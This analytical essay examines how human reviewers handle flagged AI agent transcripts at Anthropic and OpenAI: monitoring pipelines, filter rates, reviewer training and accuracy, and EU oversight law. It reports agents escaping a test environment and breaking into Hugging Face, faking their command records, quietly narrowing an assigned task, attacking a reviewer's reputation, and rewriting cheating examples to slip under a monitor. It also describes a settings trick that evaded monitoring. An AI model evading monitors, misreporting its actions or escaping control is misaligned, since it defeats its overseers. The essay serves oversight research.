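Anthropic's two best-known figures come from different documents. The first, roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, is from a 2026 publication by the company's research institute on the pace of AI development, which Pistillo and colleagues cite. The second, that people read about 50 transcripts a week, is from Anthropic's risk assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The company's next risk report gave about the same number, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is.

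The risk assessment describes the stages in between. One monitor reads only what the agents write, including their reasoning. A second also reads the instructions they received. This second monitor samples a quarter of the tool-use steps by agents in the most common programs, and much smaller shares of other traffic. Most transcripts contain many such steps, so it reads part of most transcripts from those programs.

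Software then discards 95% of the second monitor's flags as likely false alarms. Another program summarises the remaining transcripts and picks out the most worrying. Anthropic had earlier explained that it uses summaries of summaries because some harm becomes visible only across many conversations, and because people cannot read unflagged traffic at this scale and doing so would raise privacy concerns. About 30 summaries a week from the second monitor reach a researcher. People read about 50 transcripts a week from the two monitors combined.

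| Stage | Transcripts a week |
|---|---|
| Agent activity on the most-used internal platform | 50 to 100 million |
| Flagged by a monitor | about 100,000 |
| Left if software discards 95% of flags | about 5,000 |
| Read by a person | about 50 |

The first row is an estimate by Pistillo and colleagues, based on Anthropic's statement that it flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. The third row applies one monitor's discard rate to all the flags. The figures also come from different months, so the table is only a rough guide. By these figures, a person reads about one in 2,000 flagged transcripts, and at most about one in a million transcripts overall.

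If each transcript took ten minutes, as an alert does at the Eindhoven security centre, reading all 100,000 flags would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. Reading 50 a week would take about one working day. Ten minutes is probably too little, because some of these agents work for hours or a whole day on one task.

Reviewers therefore depend heavily on the filters, and they cannot learn to judge the kinds of cases that the filters remove. Anthropic reports that it regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring how many real cases they discard. Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the later steps did not pass them on, probably because those steps focus on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour.

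The company has also looked for cases that its automated systems missed. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts to check the systems that monitor training and score behavioural tests. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random or by other methods that did not rely on a model's scores, and found few important misses. This is the right kind of check, but it can easily miss rare problems. Suppose researchers spend 30 hours reading at ten minutes a transcript, and choose 60 of the 180 transcripts at random. If one in 1,000 unflagged transcripts contains a serious problem, the random sample has only about a 6% chance of including one.

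Reviewers' workload is likely to grow. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. It also kept some high-risk training environments closed until people could review them. Unless the company adds reviewers, wider monitoring means people read a smaller share of what the agents do.

### One review in detail

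An eleven-month lapse at Anthropic shows how people and software divide a large review. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who gave feedback on the company's models used them without the filter that normally blocks dangerous biological content. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people took part in roughly 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the filter also turned off its record of suspicious conversations, so reviewers received nothing at the time.

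Anthropic later had another of its models search the saved conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-team transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations contained information that could have both harmless and harmful uses.

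Reading all 62 was thorough, but the sample of 30 gives weaker assurance. If 34 of the 378 red-team transcripts had been serious, a random sample of 30 would still have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The red-team transcripts also deserved some suspicion. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 one of its contractors could probably have hired someone with bad intentions, and that a red-teaming job would have been enough. A reviewer who dismisses a transcript because of who produced it is relying on the vetting of that person.

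### Who the reviewers are

At OpenAI, the alerts went to members of the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team. At Anthropic, the reviewers are AI control researchers, who study how to limit the damage an untrustworthy AI system could do. They use the company's internal messaging system to report strange behaviour, and staff then decide how much effort to spend investigating it. Anthropic is less likely to investigate a rare failure that has no clear path to serious harm, so a decision not to investigate doesn't always mean a reviewer thought the flag was false.

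Neither company seems to have published how many reviewers it has, how it trains them, how accurate they are or how long they stay in the job. OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work, according to Pistillo and colleagues. The reviewers' job titles suggest relevant knowledge, but years of AI safety research don't show how well someone judges transcripts.

The volume of review also limits how much practice reviewers can get. The hypothetical reviewer on the power curve needed about 2,960 items to get close to the plateau. One person reading all 50 of Anthropic's weekly transcripts would need 59 weeks to see that many. If five people split the transcripts equally, each would need nearly six years.

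These researchers probably learn from other work too. Anthropic notes that its staff usually check what Mythos Preview produces and know its common mistakes, such as insecure code and exaggerated research results. Checking this work gives them practice, and people often discover such mistakes when the code fails. But this practice may not teach them much about sabotage, which an agent would try to make look like ordinary work.

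Staff who use agents also don't always read what the agents write. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August report, describes an experiment in which several agents shared a notebook while producing data for safety research. One agent became uneasy about the task and wrote that it would only refine existing methods and stop looking for new ones. Other agents followed its example. Staff mostly watched the automatic scores, which looked normal. Three days later, someone noticed that progress was slow and opened the notebook. The agents had recorded their decision in plain language, so the delay came from staff not reading the notebook rather than from misjudging its contents.

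### The untested last step

Companies test their monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm an agent might do. GovAI's main criticism is that the results cover only the monitor and not what happens after it flags an attack. A filter may discard the flagged attack before a reviewer sees it, or the reviewer may dismiss it. GovAI therefore asks companies to publish what share of synthetic attacks reaches human review and what share of those the reviewers escalate.

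If attacks pass through the steps one after another, the calculation is simple:

share of attacks recognised = share monitored × monitor's hit rate × share that survives the filters × reviewers' hit rate

Suppose a company monitors 90% of agent activity, the monitor flags 95% of the attacks in that activity, and filters pass 80% of the flagged attacks to reviewers. Reviewers then receive about 68% of all attacks. The company catches 65% of all attacks if reviewers recognise 95% of those they receive, but only 41% if they recognise 60%. The company must measure each rate on the attacks that passed the previous step, because the attacks that fool a monitor may also be the hardest for a person to recognise.

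GovAI wrote that Anthropic had not reported how many synthetic attacks survived the full process. The Mythos Preview assessment does describe a small test of part of that process, in which Anthropic hid five red-team transcripts in a day's traffic and the second stage forwarded four of them. With only five cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. Anthropic did not run a similar test for the filters on its other monitor or evaluate how well its follow-up investigations catch misbehaviour.

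OpenAI instead said that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported, as well as cases that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. GovAI replied that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. For example, agents might misbehave obviously in 30 cases and subtly in 70, with employees reporting only the obvious ones. If the monitor flagged all 30 of those but only 20 of the subtle ones, OpenAI's statement would be true even though the monitor missed half the cases.

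GovAI's objection seems right, and OpenAI's own claim supports it, because the monitor found cases that employees had not reported. Employee reports are still useful as a basic check, since a monitor that missed cases obvious to the people using the agents would be seriously flawed. But flagging every case on a short list proves little, even about obvious cases. If employees had reported 20 cases and the monitor had flagged them all, its true miss rate for such cases could still be as high as 14%. The comparison also doesn't test the people who read the alerts.

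Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has tested automatic monitors at both companies by planting failures in real agent transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues know of no comparable public test of the human reviewers. They propose that companies plant flaws throughout the agents' work and report how many get past both the monitors and the people. They warn that the result would probably be too favourable, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

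GovAI and Apollo also want companies to report delays. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that reviews almost always happen within a week of the agent's work, and within a few days when a model is new. But if a sudden incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers kept to 50 transcripts a week, they would take almost two years to reach the last flag. Staff would presumably work faster and drop other tasks in an emergency, but they might also become less accurate, and no published test shows by how much.

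### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then investigated the agents' behaviour. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August.

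Even experienced investigators had to ask OpenAI's staff how the company had compiled the sets of transcripts in order to understand them. They also requested a more complete set because the first had gaps. They could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant records of OpenAI's infrastructure.

There were also far too many transcripts to read. At ten minutes each, one person working eight hours a day could get through 288 in six days. The investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Like the companies' own staff, outside reviewers therefore had to decide how far to trust an AI system's account of what other AI systems had done.

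In an earlier METR assessment at Anthropic, one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That assessment tested the monitors and the OpenAI investigation examined the agents, but neither was designed to score the company's reviewers. Charnock and colleagues recommend that future assessments check whether staff review and escalate flags appropriately, and that assessors publish detailed reports at least every three months. The heads of both companies have promised to admit outside assessors, so someone may soon be able to measure reviewers' accuracy.

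### How accurately people judge AI material

The most relevant results come from exercises in which Anthropic trained models to misbehave and asked people to detect it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview assessment summarises several. In one, a person working with an automated auditing agent examined five models, three of which Anthropic had trained to undermine the company. The person identified all three and accused neither of the harmless ones. But three out of three is compatible with a true hit rate as low as 44%, and Anthropic had not trained these models to hide what they were doing.

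In another exercise, people reviewed the results of automated tests on four subtly misaligned models and four ordinary ones, with much less time than a real investigation would allow. In all four misaligned models, they found deception serious enough to justify a major investigation. They also found concerning behaviour in all four ordinary models, though to a lesser degree. Anthropic attributes this to how it trained the ordinary models.

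If reviewers in this exercise escalate anything concerning, they recognise all four misaligned models but also raise a false alarm on every ordinary model. If they escalate only behaviour that calls for a major investigation, they still recognise all four and apparently raise no false alarms.

In a more recent exercise, Anthropic's assessment failed to detect a model that misbehaved in plausible situations, but not in those that Anthropic's staff currently create when they use agents. The monitors did recognise the harmful behaviour when it occurred. The failure is weak evidence about people's judgement, because they can judge only the behaviour that a test brings out.

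Participants in these exercises looked at many of a model's outputs before judging whether it was misaligned. Reviewers of flagged material usually have to judge a single transcript, which contains less evidence. At least half of the models examined in the two exercises were misaligned, while serious cases in a company's queue may be very rare.

People can become very good at a simpler task, recognising text that an AI system wrote. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, hired people to label 300 articles, about half of them written by AI. The majority vote of five people who often used AI for their own writing was wrong about only one article. These five people had no special training or feedback for the task.

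The majority vote overstates how accurate each person was. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right about 99% of the time. The participants had also already received a kind of feedback, because when they asked an AI system for text, they knew where it came from and could learn what such writing looks like. Reviewers of agent transcripts already know that an AI system wrote them. They have to judge whether its actions were harmful, and everyday use of AI seldom gives them feedback on that judgment.

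People can also defer to an agent without noticing. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose it 86% of the time. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often people would have chosen the option without the agent's influence. The trial also involved people taking advice from agents, so it is better evidence about approving an agent's proposal than about judging a flagged transcript. Still, it is a reason to have reviewers look at the agent's actions before they read its explanation.

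### What European law requires of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, education and policing, so that people can oversee them properly. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

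Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a length of training or a minimum accuracy, so each organisation has to decide for itself how long to train its overseers and whether they are competent.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Requiring both reviewers to agree makes sense where a false match could lead to the arrest of an innocent person, but it would be a poor choice for a team that is mainly worried about missing an attack.

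Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Coding agents that a company uses for its own research are not on the high-risk list as such, so these articles would not normally cover the people who review their transcripts.

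## Which findings from intelligence monitoring hold for AI review teams

A finding about one kind of review applies to another if both share the feature that causes it. Airport screeners, for example, miss more weapons when weapons are rare. If rarity causes the misses, people who review AI transcripts should also miss more sabotage when sabotage is rare, even though they read text rather than X-ray images. The NSA's programme for new language analysts lasts up to three years, but it includes tours of several offices, so a company that keeps its reviewers in one team has no reason to expect their training to take as long.

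This test applies to one finding at a time, so it can't show whether AI review as a whole resembles intelligence work. It also requires knowing what caused the original finding, which is often uncertain. For example, people miss rare targets partly because they want more evidence before reporting one and partly because they stop looking sooner. Wanting more evidence should affect reviewers equally whether they read a one-page summary or the full transcript, but stopping sooner probably matters more with the full transcript, which may record a whole day of an agent's work.

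### Who has made the comparison

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) applied methods from intelligence and cyber-threat analysis to AI systems that act outside human control. Many of the 14 practitioners interviewed doubted that methods built for human attackers would transfer directly. One experienced investigator called the analogy "more restrictive than helpful". Analysts can use the politics, money and legal risks of a newly discovered group of human attackers to guess what it wants, but they have no such background on an escaped AI agent.

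Bollinger and colleagues accept this for escaped agents but not for agents working inside an organisation. The latter have known instructions, permissions and supervisors, so investigators can treat them much as they would an employee under suspicion. Reviewers at AI companies mostly handle cases involving agents of this second kind.

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) want the US government to adapt its programmes against disloyal or careless staff, including continuous vetting and monitoring, to the AI models it uses for sensitive work. Retired FBI special agent Steve Kelly discussed insider threats and AI with Buck Shlegeris in a recorded conversation, *Control & Computer Security*.

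*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges Google DeepMind's assumption that oversight of its internal AI systems would work at least as well as oversight of its staff. It argues that ordinary oversight has failed to prevent severe harm in other powerful organisations, that review capacity is unlikely to keep up with the amount AI systems produce, and that people check less carefully as they come to trust a system.

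*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes a hypothetical case that combines intelligence monitoring with review of an AI's behavior. An intelligence agency gives an AI agent access to suspects' group chats and has it flag bomb threats to a human officer. The officer has to judge the chats and also notice if the agent starts to flag the wrong things. One proposed safeguard is extra screening of flagged conversations before anyone acts on them, which would reduce false alarms but can't reveal a threat the agent failed to flag.

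These comparisons mostly concern threats and safeguards. Applying the evidence about how reviewers learn to AI companies is still largely inference.

### Rare cases and missing answers

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published what share of its review queue consists of real cases. Serious cases are evidently rare among all transcripts. But filters remove most flags, so the 50 or so transcripts that Anthropic's staff read each week could contain a much higher share of real cases than a queue of network alerts.

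Prevalence also depends on what counts as a real problem. An agent may exaggerate its results every week and never sabotage anything. Reviewers' tendency to miss rare problems therefore probably holds for sabotage but may hardly apply to exaggeration. The size of the effect is uncertain for both, because most of the experiments used pictures that people judged in seconds.

The finding that people learn slowly without feedback seems the safest to apply to AI review teams, because a dismissed transcript, like a dismissed phone call or network alert, is normally not looked at again. If 1% of the transcripts are real cases, someone who reads 50 a week will see about one every two weeks. If this reviewer catches 80% of them, they will miss about five a year and may never find out about any of those.

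Answers can also arrive very late. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that an early version of one of its models had been involved in a security incident in January. Staff found the transcripts while collecting material for METR. As far as the company's account shows, nobody had reviewed the transcripts earlier and wrongly dismissed them, so the case illustrates delay rather than poor judgement.

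Anthropic then searched about 481 million stored transcripts for signs of internet access, and its model Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first search flagged. The search found the four known incidents again. Most intelligence agencies would find a review like this difficult. They can search old intercepts too, but they may never learn whether two people on a recorded call were planning anything. A transcript usually includes the commands an agent ran, so a reviewer can often establish whether the agent deleted a file or contacted an outside address.

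AI reviewers can establish what an agent did more easily than whether it was trying to deceive anyone. They could therefore learn to recognise harmful actions quickly but harmful intentions slowly, if at all. Even the record of actions can be wrong. Charnock and colleagues report that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Agents had also learned to fake the record of their commands, which affected about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators examined.

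### What a reviewer has to know

NSA language analysts need years of study before they can understand an intercepted conversation. Most people who review coding agents can already read the language and code the agents write, so they may not need comparable language training.

Other specialist knowledge does have a counterpart in AI review. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, draw on experience in security centres and give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers. When a monitor flags a decision, a reviewer must decide whether it was defensible or discriminatory, which takes knowledge of banking as well as practice with alerts. A reviewer who is reliable on transcripts from coding agents might be close to a beginner on these decisions.

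Local knowledge seems to matter as much at AI companies as in security centres. In its test of Anthropic's monitoring, METR found that changing one setting could make an agent's activity appear to come from a different program, and so much less likely to be monitored. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's own systems. Teams will probably depend on senior reviewers for this kind of knowledge, and lose some of it when those reviewers leave.

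Experience from intelligence work could also mislead a new AI reviewer. Bollinger and colleagues describe an agent that was told to get its code accepted and, when a reviewer rejected it, tried to damage the reviewer's reputation. An analyst used to human motives might look for a grudge, but the attack was a way to complete the task. Three of the experts they consulted suggested looking for work far more thorough than a task requires, because human attackers usually do the minimum. This sign is plausible, but the experts had no confirmed case of a fully autonomous rogue attack to test it on.

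Bollinger and colleagues recommend challenging such assumptions with techniques that include Analysis of Competing Hypotheses. When Mandel and colleagues tested that method with working analysts, it did not make the analysts' estimates more accurate, so its long history in intelligence is a weak reason for an AI team to adopt it without a trial.

### New models and agents that adapt

Breast cancers look much the same on X-rays from year to year, and earthquakes obey the same physics, but AI developers release new models every few months and give them new tools. Srikumar and Nguyen report that tools for taking action, such as editing files or making payments, rose from 27% of the tools agents used in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A reviewer who trained on agents that mostly looked things up would since have had to learn to recognize dangerous payments and file changes.

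Useful signs can also disappear. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and METR found that monitors with access to this reasoning caught 80% of bad behaviour on average, compared with 52% without it. Human reviewers may well rely on the same text. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6, at completing tasks without written reasoning, according to tests that Charnock and colleagues cite. It is also better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

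If a new model arrives every four months and nothing reviewers learned about the old one still applies, a person who reads 50 transcripts a week would see about 870 before having to start learning again. By then, the hypothetical reviewer's error rate would have fallen from 30% to about 11% on the power curve, but only to 19% on the exponential curve.

Much of what reviewers learn from working with one generation of AI models probably carries over to the next. Radiologists adjusted quickly to tomosynthesis, but its images resembled the ones they already read. Nobody knows whether two generations of AI models are as similar in the ways that matter to a reviewer.

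Unlike tumours, people under surveillance may also try to avoid detection. Suspects who expect a wiretap, for example, speak in code. Most mistakes AI agents make are ordinary, but the faked command records in the Hugging Face incident show that agents can learn to mislead the people and programs that read their transcripts.

Charnock and colleagues describe a test in which Anthropic had a model repeatedly rewrite known examples of cheating while it could read the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of the examples fell below the threshold for serious concern. Anthropic considers these conditions unrealistically hostile and says it doesn't train its models against this monitor. A developer that trained a model against its monitor could teach the model to hide its cheating, and the signs reviewers knew best might be among the first to disappear.

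Learning curves from mammography may be a reasonable guide to how reviewers improve over time at catching careless mistakes. They are probably too optimistic for deliberate sabotage, for which FBI linguists listening for coded speech are a closer comparison.

Copies of the same model tend to behave alike, so once an AI review team confirms a case, it can search every other transcript from that model for the same pattern. People who monitor human suspects lack this advantage, because a code that one suspect uses on the telephone may not help with the next suspect.

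### Small queues and cheap test cases

Each analyst at Canada's outbreak-monitoring network faces hundreds of articles a day, while Anthropic's reviewers share about 50 transcripts a week. With so few transcripts, too little practice is a bigger worry than exhaustion, although each transcript may take much longer to review than an article.

Srikumar and Nguyen warn that people who oversee AI could suffer the burnout common in security centres. The warning applies more to a bank with thousands of flags a day than to a research team with 50 a week. It would also apply to the research team if the company sent human reviewers a tenth of its 100,000 weekly flags.

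A small queue doesn't guarantee careful reading. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports that military officers took as little as 20 seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI system. At that speed a reviewer could clear all 50 transcripts in about 17 minutes, and a chart of completed reviews wouldn't show that they were rushed.

AI developers can make test cases more easily than intelligence agencies, which have trouble finding enough past cases with trustworthy answers. A developer can instruct a model to sabotage a task, save the transcript and show it to every reviewer. The developer can also run the same task without the sabotage to get a harmless transcript for comparison.

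GovAI cautions that results on synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. That is hard to check because real sabotage is rare. Editing one harmful step into a genuine transcript would at least keep the rest of the transcript realistic. But a model told to misbehave may do so more obviously than one that misbehaves unprompted, and reviewers trained on instructed misbehavior could be overconfident when judging the unprompted kind.

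### One reviewer with 50 transcripts a week

On the invented power curve, one person who reads all 50 transcripts a week gets close to the plateau after 59 weeks. If 1% of the transcripts are real cases, that person needs 144 weeks to collect the 72 real cases required to show a hit rate of about 75%.

The 59-week estimate applies only if the reviewer learns the right answer every time. The cautious reviewer described earlier escalates about 11% of transcripts. If the reviewer gets answers only for those, and learns only from them, the same progress takes more than ten years.

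Studying archived transcripts with known answers could shorten the learning period. At ten minutes each, a reviewer's 50 ordinary transcripts a week take about one working day. Adding 50 archived transcripts a week would cut the learning period from 59 weeks to 30. Adding 200, which would fill the rest of the working week, would cut it to 12.

Practice of this kind can't show that the reviewer is reliable on the job. The team needs seeded items to show that. The table shows how long it takes to collect 72 real cases this way. Every row after the first counts only seeded cases.

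| Added to the 50 ordinary transcripts each week | Share of real cases in the queue | Weeks to 72 real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 144 |
| Seeded cases, one item in 20 | 6% | 27 |
| 5 seeded cases | 10% | 14 |
| 5 seeded cases and 95 harmless archived transcripts | 4% | 14 |

Making real cases more common tends to raise the hit rate, so the third row could overstate how well the reviewer would do in ordinary work. The fourth row reduces this problem by adding harmless material, which takes about 16 more hours a week to read. An archive can supply this material because harmless transcripts are plentiful.

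Twelve weeks of heavy practice followed by 14 weeks of seeded testing would take six months. Without heavy practice or seeded testing, reviewers would need 59 weeks to learn and another 144 to be tested. That is almost four years, and the company would have replaced its models several times by then. Even in six months it may release one or two new models, so the team would need to keep making new test cases with the current one, because reviewers would mostly learn how older models behave from an archive of older transcripts.

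The six-month estimate also assumes short transcripts. If each takes 30 minutes to review, the 50 ordinary transcripts take up 25 hours of a 40-hour week, leaving time for about 30 practice transcripts. Learning then takes 37 weeks, and testing with five seeded cases a week brings the total to about a year.

The learning exponent b, set at 0.3 in the calculation, affects the estimate more than any of this. A b of 0.4 would cut the 59 weeks to eight, while a b of 0.2 would stretch them to more than 12 years, even at 250 transcripts a week. A team could start to narrow this range by giving new reviewers a fresh set of archived transcripts every month and recording their errors.

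### Whether human skill will matter less

One objection to investing in reviewers is that AI monitors will soon do the job better. At Anthropic, software already deals with nearly all flags before a person sees them. The software is also getting cheaper to run. Srikumar and Nguyen note that Anthropic cut the extra computation needed for one set of filters from 23% to about 1% by checking all traffic lightly and analysing only the suspicious part in depth. Human reading has no prospect of a similar drop in cost.

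Researchers are also building AI agents to replace the first tier of security analysts. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces a test called ALERT-BENCH, in which a system starts with one alert, searches a working security database for evidence and decides whether to escalate. New analysts at the Eindhoven security centre do a similar job.

Results from related tests depend heavily on the task. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 74 studies. In one, the model GPT-4o answered 91% of multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity correctly, while 30 human experts averaged 72%. In another, which followed the steps of real threat analysis, analysts would not accept any model's reports on complex attackers. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so neither result is much evidence about the best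 current systems.

Reviewers can matter more as monitors improve. Suppose agents carry out 100 attacks, a monitor flags 70 of them, and reviewers recognise 80% of the flagged attacks. The monitor misses 30 attacks and the reviewers miss 14, about a third of all misses. If a better monitor flags 95 and reviewers still recognise 80% of those, the monitor misses five and the reviewers miss 19, about four-fifths of all misses.

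Human skill would matter less if companies let the monitor's decisions stand without review. That makes sense for the kinds of flags that the monitor demonstrably judges more accurately than a person does, because a human reviewer would mostly add errors. The disagreement is about how to demonstrate that the monitor is more accurate.

Charnock and colleagues give reasons not to assume that a monitor is accurate. METR found that simple tricks reliably fooled Anthropic's monitors, even when METR warned the monitors about the attack. The AI agents that helped investigate the Hugging Face incident were often unreliable, and running them on about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries cost roughly $400,000. The external critique of Google DeepMind's safety case adds that AI systems may help write the monitors and records later used to check AI systems, and a flaw in one could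 then hide a flaw in the other.

Bollinger and colleagues think only AI can search material fast enough, but they want people to confirm what it finds and decide what to do. Palmieri and colleagues also recommend that analysts remain responsible for verification. Both arrangements would leave people with the harder cases, where the evidence is incomplete or the monitors' results conflict. Reviewers would then have fewer easy cases to learn from, so teams might need practice on archived cases even more.

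Checking a monitor also takes skill. Suppose a company wants to know whether at least one in 1,000 of the transcripts its monitor dismisses contains serious misbehaviour. At that rate, a perfect reviewer would have to read about 3,000 randomly chosen dismissed transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding a case. A reviewer who recognises 80% of real cases would need to read about 3,700, and one who recognises half would need to read about 6,000. At ten minutes per transcript, the weakest reviewer would spend 500 more hours reading than the perfect one.
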